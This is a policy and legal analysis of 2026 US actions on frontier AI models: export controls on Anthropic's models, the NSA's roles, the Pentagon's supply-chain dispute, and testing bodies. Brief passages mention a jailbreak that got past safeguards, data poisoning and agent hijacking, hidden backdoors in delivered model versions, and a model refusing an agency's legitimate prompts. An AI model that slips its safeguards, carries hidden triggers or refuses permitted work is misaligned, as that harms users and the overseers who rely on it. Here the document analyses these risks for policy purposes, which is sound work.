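Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger of a controlled item ending up with the wrong people. Semafor reported a related worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. The choice of customers has little to do with Fable 5's safeguards, so the Amazon report may not have been the only reason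 for the controls.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99% figure does not measure how well the classifier would handle a new technique.

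CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they meant the old safeguards too, CAISI's tests support lifting the controls but make it harder to see why Commerce imposed them. The quoted words are Anthropic's, and CAISI's own assessment may have been more qualified.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments from Lutnick's last letter. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

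- Government testers would get earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. Anthropic staff would work alongside them.
- Anthropic would tell officials about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards so that they could test them.
- It would provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.
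- It would help develop a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter defines no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. Developers benefit from a lenient scale, but even an imperfect one would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about in June.

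### The legal grounds for the letter

Export controls usually work through published rules that list which goods, destinations or buyers require a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can act faster by privately sending one company an "is-informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No previously known letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

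Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the bureau to require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

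The statute suits a new technology, but it includes a procedure. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), cites the next paragraph of the same section, which they read as requiring agencies to consult each other and notify the public before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. They also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

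The regulation allows Commerce to send a private letter that takes effect immediately, but it concerns military intelligence in particular countries. The Russian army is unlikely to gain access to a model through a Canadian law firm or a Japanese hospital. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for everyone abroad.

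Commerce could defend the wide ban as a precaution, since a Chinese or Russian agency can easily pose as a customer from another country. That risk would explain a ban on anonymous users abroad much better than a ban on Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose names and nationalities the company knows.

### Is a model "technology"?

Both provisions apply only if export law covers the model. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Instructions needed to make an export-controlled radar part, for example, clearly meet this definition. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter never identified any item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary to develop, produce or use.

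The answer also depends on which part of the system Commerce means. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the weights the best fit, because whoever has them has the technology. But the weights stay on the company's servers when customers use a model online, so a control on weights would affect few people besides foreign employees who work with them directly. Those employees were also among the first people the government let back in on June 26.

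The model's answers might also count as exports. If a model writes an attack program for a foreign user, that text might count as information needed for controlled hacking tools. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concedes that this theory would avoid some difficulties, since the user clearly receives the answer. However, the order named the two models and didn't specify any kind of answer. Most questions people ask a model have nothing to do with controlled items, so the theory is a better argument for filtering out dangerous answers than for a complete ban.

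Commerce had previously taken a narrower approach. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put certain model weights under export control, but Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would rescind it, saying it stifled American innovation. The rule was never enforced, and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not remove it from the regulations until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Commerce could hardly have relied on the rule in June after promising to rescind it.

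Loveless, an export lawyer, makes a broader case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. The argument explains the law's purpose convincingly, but it doesn't link these two models to a controlled item.

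### Is using a model over the internet an "export"?

Even if a model is technology, Commerce can require a licence only for an export or something the law treats as one. Sending an item abroad is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. The legal term for revealing it is "release", which here does not mean launching a product.

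Fable 5's users send it questions and get answers without seeing its weights or code. Commerce's earlier position on this kind of use favours Anthropic. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export controls as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The Harvard Law Review essay also cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release.

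Congress has also assumed that the law has a gap. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill, which has not become law, is weaker evidence of a gap than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes want to confirm a power that an agency already has.

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If a rival can reproduce much of a model this way, giving access to it starts to resemble giving away the technology. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of distillation.

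The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. An engineer can reverse-engineer source code from object code with a lot of effort, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed export rule. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make object code an export, it is hard to see why it should make a model's answers one. Commerce's argument would be stronger if distillation became much easier than reverse engineering. Even then, it would be a reason to limit mass querying, but a poor reason to stop a foreign student from asking a single question.

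On balance, the critics' reading of the existing rules on remote access is more convincing. A court might still have hesitated to overrule the government on a national security matter. Rozenshtein also called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the letter.

Commerce could put future controls on firmer legal ground. Mayer Brown suggests a public, temporary listing based on technical features, which would apply to every developer's models. The bureau's November 2026 chip rule shows another way to control remote use. It requires licences to export advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Because the rule covers the export of the chips themselves, the bureau does not need to show that using a computer remotely counts as an export.

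### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable 5, sued the government on June 23. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to block its enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", a category including books and films that Congress has shielded from controls imposed under emergency powers.

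Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never decided whether a model is technology or whether access is an export. A later challenge could end the same way, because Commerce can lift a control faster than a judge can rule. Spencer Fane's lawyers had represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the order may not be impartial.

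### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without having received any such order, as far as is publicly known. The company said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had shown the government its plans and the capabilities of the three models in the series (Sol, Terra and Luna) before launch. The preview opened the same day Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again.

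The government's stated concern was cybersecurity (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). OpenAI objected that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. It went along because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*), and because it wanted to help develop a repeatable process for later models. The general release came 13 days after the preview.

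The delay harmed OpenAI less than the shutdown harmed Anthropic. Customers waiting for a new model can keep using the old one, whereas Legion and others had already built Fable 5 into their products. This is a good practical reason to raise objections before a release.

### How voluntary is the review?

The review under Executive Order 14409 is legally voluntary, but the order does not change Commerce's export powers. Spencer Fane concludes that the threat of directives under those powers makes the scheme "coercive in practice". The law firm Ropes & Gray makes the milder prediction that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the standard everyone has to meet.

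The June case only partly supports the charge of coercion, because Anthropic had already cooperated. It had worked with the US government and Britain's AISI to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the letter still came three days after release. So taking part in testing does not protect a company from an order. According to the government, the letter came because Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model when officials asked. A developer can probably decline a review without much immediate danger, but it takes a larger risk if it refuses a specific request about a model that officials already consider unsafe.

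Doubts about the legal basis don't help a company much at that moment, because it has to choose within hours between obeying and risking criminal charges, while a court might take months to rule in its favour. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove observes that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale.

Still, export law is poorly suited to stopping a release. Lutnick's letter did not bar Anthropic from serving American citizens or permanent residents, who lost access only because the company couldn't identify them. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could keep offering a model in the United States under the same order. Open-weight models are harder to control because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available, so an order issued after the weights were public might have no effect.

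### Other ways to apply pressure

The government can also put pressure on developers as a large customer. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. A federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A divided appeals court panel later let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Losing contracts hurts a company but doesn't take its model off the market. The pressure is greatest on developers that depend on sales to the government or its contractors.

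The Defense Production Act, the basis of Biden's reporting duty, could help officials learn about a model or, by giving defence orders priority, obtain it early. Those uses do not include the power to keep the model from everyone else. A president who tried to use the Act that way would face the question of whether Congress had authorised it, the issue on which Truman lost the steel mills case.

Sanctions law seems closer to the purpose, because the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services for Russia. But the emergency powers statute behind those sanctions contains the protection for informational materials that Legion invoked. Another emergency order, on information technology and foreign adversaries, targets imports. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, no single set of rules squarely supports what Commerce did in June.

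### Should Congress create a power to block releases?

Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. On the day it shut down its models, it repeated that officials should have this power, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued the same in an essay days earlier, proposing that the decision rest on a third-party assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Large developers can afford to comply with such rules more easily than start-ups can, so Anthropic's support is partly in its own interest. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, because a voluntary system can't stop a release if the developer refuses to hold back a model that would let thousands of criminals hack into hospitals.

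Supporters also point to China. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that China requires a security assessment and a filing before a company offers generative AI to the public, and that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Chinese developers have still advanced quickly. This is good evidence that an approval step need not stop an industry, but weaker evidence that officials can judge dangerous capabilities, because the Chinese rules also serve to control models' output.

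The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows where to set the limit. No test score has a proven link to real harm, and attackers can get past every known safeguard to some degree. Anthropic warned that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. A statute would have to specify whether regulators should judge a model by how dangerous it is in itself or by how much danger it adds beyond what people can already get. On Anthropic's evidence, Fable 5 would have failed a rule against any successful bypass but passed a rule that limits added danger.

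Wrongly blocking a model also harms people. The think tank CEPA argues that the June shutdown hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown, which Graylin and Rosenwasser see as a direct response. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the order could have prompted its sales pitch about access without borders, but not the model's development. Even so, a foreign hospital that lost Fable 5 overnight has good reason to prefer a model it can keep on its own machines.

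Officials could also use the power to punish companies they dislike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. This danger is at least as strong an objection to the present arrangement as to a statute. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the administration's "least answerable" instrument. A law could require written evidence, the same test for every developer, a time limit and a quick appeal to a judge, none of which Anthropic got.

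The June case therefore strengthens the argument for a statute, provided that Congress also limits the use of is-informed letters against models. Otherwise an administration that found the new procedure too slow could go back to sending letters, and companies would face two ways of losing a model instead of one. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, would not settle this. According to the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, the bill would make companies build an emergency shutdown into their systems in case a model goes out of control, which is a separate question from whether a model should be released to the public.

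## What part do intelligence and military agencies play?

Intelligence and military agencies test AI models for danger, but they also buy the models, use them against other countries, and protect the companies that build them. One agency can have all four roles with the same model, and each role gives it a different interest.

| Role | What the agency needs from the developer | What the agency hopes for |
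|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Early access and an honest account of the model's weaknesses | To find any danger before release |
| Protector | Details of the company's staff, buildings and networks | To keep the weights away from foreign spies |
| Customer | A reliable model with few restrictions on its use | To get the best model quickly |
| Intelligence user or attacker | A model that is good at breaking in, and silence about how it is used | To find flaws in foreign networks that stay open |

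Some of these roles support each other. Agency staff who break into foreign networks can write realistic hacking tests, and an agency that intercepts a foreign intelligence service's plans can warn the company being targeted. But a developer may be less open about its model's weaknesses if the agency assessing the model is also negotiating a contract with the developer.

### NSA's two missions

The NSA has a defensive mission and an intelligence mission. Its cybersecurity staff protect national security systems, such as the computers that control weapons or carry intelligence, and help the companies that supply the military. Its signals intelligence staff collect foreign communications and other electronic signals for policymakers and commanders. Both groups benefit from knowing about software flaws. If a flaw turns up in a router that the US Army and a foreign ministry both use, the defenders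 will want the manufacturer to fix it, while the intelligence collectors may prefer to leave it unfixed so they can use it to spy on the ministry.

General Paul Nakasone, then NSA's director, announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center*, he wanted the centre to draw on foreign intelligence and help companies understand threats to their intellectual property. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* adds that it would combine NSA's existing AI security work and develop evaluation methods for defence agencies and their contractors.

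The centre is part of NSA's defensive side. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which uses the centre's new name, places it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where NSA works with private companies. NSA says the centre's purpose is to protect AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". For example, an enemy might slip false examples into a model's training data, hijack an agent with hidden instructions, or get a model to repeat classified documents. This work mostly concerns attacks on AI systems. Executive Order 14409 gives NSA's director part of a separate job, judging how dangerous a model is to others.

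NSA also wants to use the models. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies NSA was talking to or say whether any had provided an unreleased model.

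The best-documented case involves NSA and Anthropic's Mythos model. Defense One cites a New York Times report, based on current and former officials, that the agency was experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and evaluate how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities* relays a less certain report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside NSA to adapt the model. If these accounts are right, NSA uses models from a company whose products its director may have to assess.

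### Who gets to know about a flaw?

The US government already has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying. It is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" means competing interests), and the White House published its charter in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a board of intelligence, military and civilian officials. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much intelligence it could yield. It then tells the manufacturer or keeps the flaw secret for a time. The NSA provides the board's secretariat.

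A model that finds flaws quickly could overload this procedure. The news digest *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. It also reports that Morgan Adamski, a former NSA executive director, warned that officials would soon have to debate which of these flaws to disclose and which to keep for attack. If a model found 5,000 serious flaws and the board spent half an hour on each, the reviews would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time meetings. Officials would have to sort most flaws by a general rule, and the choice of rule would matter more than the decision on any single flaw.

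Early access makes the conflict worse. In the weeks before trusted partners get a covered model, NSA could use it to find flaws in widely used software before the software's makers can use it to look for them. The agency would then have a reason to keep the most useful flaws secret, and perhaps to prefer that the partners get the model later. There is no public evidence that NSA has used a pre-release review in this way.

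Several things limit the temptation:

- Secret flaws do not stay secret for long. Once Apple or Microsoft has the same model, it will probably find many of the same flaws and fix them. Open-weight models are only about half a year behind, so foreign attackers may find the rest.
- Americans use most of the affected software too. Keeping a flaw in a popular browser leaves US banks and hospitals exposed, which gives the board's civilian members a strong argument for disclosure. The argument is weaker for software that only a foreign military uses.
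- The developer can search for flaws before it hands over the model and report them to the manufacturers itself.

A written rule would be more dependable than these incentives. The government could allow reviewers to use a pre-release model only for assessment, or require them to tell the manufacturer about every flaw they find during the review. The White House has not published the framework that might contain such a rule. A contract could also help or hurt, because the 2017 charter recognises that agreements with private partners can restrict what the government discloses. Aspen Digital compares early access to models with the early years of flaw disclosure, when researchers and manufacturers followed no consistent rules, and argues for standards developed through public debate.

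### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump's memorandum on AI in national security agencies, NSPM-11, is public except for a classified annex. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) dates it June 5, three days after Executive Order 14409. The memorandum "rescinds and replaces" Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance.

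The testing duties in Trump's replacement memorandum are mostly about whether AI systems work reliably and securely for the agencies that use them. The memorandum does not repeat Biden's list of dangers that agencies had to test for, so classified testing for danger now depends on the executive order and on voluntary agreements with developers.

NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days, until September 3, for some tasks and 120 days, until October 3, for others.

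| Task | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for secure computing facilities, including an AI test range if Congress provides the money | The president's science adviser and budget director, with defence, energy and intelligence officials | September 3 |
| Rules for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the budget director | September 3 |
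| Standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation | NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence | October 3 |
| Joint strategy on AI risk, with minimum security practices | Defence and intelligence chiefs and NSA's director | October 3 |
| Partnerships to protect AI companies | Defence, energy and intelligence chiefs, and NSA through its AI Security Center | October 3 |

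The two officials responsible for the standard testing methods must send them to the White House for review before publishing them "where appropriate", so some may never become public. A test range would give agencies a shared place to test models under realistic conditions, with computers secure enough for secret missions.

The partnerships would let NSA share threat intelligence with companies, for example by warning a developer that a foreign service was trying to recruit one of its engineers. Besides vetting staff and securing data centres, agencies may do security research that no company could do alone and provide technical support like that given to defence contractors. Providing this help lets NSA see a company's defences up close.

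The White House also told agencies to cancel contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that suppliers must not be able to disable or alter systems that American forces rely on. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become requirements in government contracts.

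The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders responsible for preventing it, but it relies on agencies to police themselves and creates no rights that a person could enforce in court.

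### Testing a model before soldiers and analysts use it

An agency that wants to use a model tests it much as it would test a vehicle or a radio. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a case described later in this section, gives an unusually clear account of this testing. According to the order, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test every new Claude model before they approve it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline for models. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests, and it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.

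The Pentagon also checks the supplier. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, Claude received a separate authorisation for sensitive but unclassified government data. Neither process measures how good the model's answers are.

Congress wants the military to test AI models more uniformly. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires a team to oversee the assessments. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* says the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads the team, which must assess major systems by 2028 and disband by 2030. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2027 as the deadline for an assessment framework, which must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. Lawfare adds that the framework must also cover compliance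 with ethical principles.

On this timetable, several generations of models could enter service before the framework is ready. A framework can still be useful if it sets out how to test any model for a given job, because the jobs change more slowly than the models.

The same act bans the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the defence secretary can grant exceptions for research and evaluation, so military testers can still study Chinese models. The act also creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials to plan for much more advanced AI, LawAI reports. Committee drafts of the fiscal 2027 act include provisions on autonomous weapons, AI purchasing and adversaries' AI, but these could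 change before Congress passes it.

Intelligence agencies have their own rules under two sections of the 2026 act, which Lawfare summarises. Each agency must track how effective, safe, fair and lawful its AI systems are, and the agencies must together set testing standards for common uses. The standards depend on risk, so a model that suggests whom to put under surveillance should face stricter tests than one that formats reports. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* shows that the intelligence agencies' AI policies also apply to publicly available models that they run on classified networks, so those models are not exempt from testing.

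### Fit for use or dangerous to the public?

The same behaviour can count in a model's favour in a test for danger and against it in a test of fitness for use. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Refusals to discuss dangerous microbes would count as a success in a test of safeguards, but they made the model less useful to an agency that fights epidemics. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work.

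Hacking skill that counts as a warning sign in a safety test can also make a model more attractive to military customers. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations.

Danger tests measure the best a model can do, while fitness tests measure how often it fails and how badly. One successful break-in in ten attempts may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying, but an analyst could not rely on a model that translated only one document in ten correctly. Even 95% accuracy may be too low. If a commander's decision depends on 20 documents and the errors are independent, the chance that the model translates all of them correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

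An agency that bought a model after thorough acceptance tests would still need separate tests to judge whether releasing it to the public was safe. A model that is too unreliable for the Army can still help a criminal who is willing to keep trying, and a model can be excellent at translation without making anyone more able to cause harm.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, officials asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It had no technical way to enforce these contractual bans and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

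Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, based his objections partly on the company's own testing. He told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also objected to mass surveillance, partly because he thought the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. Pentagon officials maintained that the military should decide how to use its tools, within the law.

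On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

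Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3 under two procurement laws. The main justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the contractor's use.

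Once a Claude model is deployed on the Pentagon's systems, it does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or turn it off, so the fear of a remote shutdown was unfounded. Government lawyers later focused instead on the risk that Anthropic might deliver a new version with a hidden change.

Testing can deal with part of that risk. If Anthropic trained a new version to refuse certain military tasks, testers who gave it those tasks would probably notice, and the Pentagon could keep the old version while it looked for another supplier. A backdoor with a secret trigger would be much harder to find, but that is true of any company's model. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models, so the remaining question was whether officials trusted Anthropic.

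### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because the two procurement laws send challenges to different courts. The courts reached opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The law at issue covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for criticising them in public. She also cited Michael's email of March 4, the day after the designation, which told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but objected to the wider penalties.

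The federal appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a war. On September 25, they ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

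The 2018 law is broader because it covers manipulation by "any person" and does not mention an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". He also rejected the argument that the Pentagon could keep the version it had tested, reasoning that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and keep it out of defence work.

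Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny, she pointed out that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", which suggests deliberate deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also warned that the company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, replies that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology puts operations at risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

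AFPI is right about the risk, which is a good reason to avoid depending on one supplier but a weaker reason to apply a sabotage law to a company that announced its limits in advance. Henderson's reading therefore seems better, though the majority's is the law for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

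### When the customer is also the assessor

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, also affected agencies that test models for danger. After Trump's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had spent a year testing Claude for nuclear risks, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Offices in the Commerce Department, which houses the government's testing centre, removed Anthropic's products from their systems. It is not publicly known whether any danger testing stopped. A court order suspended the ban on March 26.

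Within weeks, Mythos gave officials a strong reason to work with Anthropic again. The company briefed several agencies on the model before announcing it on April 7, and news outlets soon reported that NSA was using it. NSA is part of the department that had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Defense One describes NSA's access as a carve-out. Officials may have thought the model's benefits outweighed the risk, but the arrangement is hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own products.

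There is no evidence that officials used the results of a danger test against Anthropic in the contract dispute. Michael's memo was about contract terms, public statements and control of the model. Still, the case might lead other developers to say less about their models' limits. Anthropic told a customer that its product was not reliable enough for a particular use, which is the kind of information an assessor needs, and the disagreement ended with an attempt to cut the company off from the whole federal government.

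The opposite danger is that an agency becomes too lenient because it wants to use the model. An NSA official whose colleagues rely on a company's best model may hesitate to report a finding that would damage the agency's relationship with the company. Having separate teams for testing and purchasing would reduce both problems, as would barring assessors from passing a developer's disclosures to contract negotiators.

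NSPM-11 offers a smaller safeguard. An agency that cancels a company's contracts under the memorandum can make exceptions of up to a year for "test and evaluation arrangements", but must report each one to the White House. The government could then keep testing the models of a company it refuses to buy from, if the company was still willing to share them.

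## Who should do the testing, and how much should be public?

If NSA should not judge models it also wants to use, a civilian agency could judge them instead. The United States already has a civilian tester, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), but in late 2026 it had little money, no permanent director and no law defining its job.

### The civilian tester in late 2026

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gave a higher total of about $15 million for the year, because it included a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, and put AISI's funding at almost six times that total. The two accounts roughly agree on AISI's budget, which works out to about $80 million in the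 first and just under $90 million in the second.

Tests cost much less to run than to build, as AISI's experience with Zero Energy showed, so an institute needs skilled staff above all. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, a $10 million annual budget would cover 33 of them and leave almost nothing for computers.

The centre had three leaders in about four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. Axios reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became the centre's acting director as well. He still held both jobs in November.

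The centre also became more secretive. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On June 9, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. In *CAISI Letter*, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) cited that report and asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible and work alongside the NSA.

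The halt was partial. NIST's list of the centre's work since June includes two pieces of general guidance, one of them the draft on measuring uplift, and evaluations of three Chinese models, but none devoted to an American model. Foreign models are also the easier subject, because the centre can download many of them without promising a developer confidentiality.

Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that the latest reports reportedly no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Trump's AI Action Plan had told the centre to study how far Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. He also asked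 Lutnick to justify the departures of both directors, the removal of the web pages about testing agreements, and the blocked reports.

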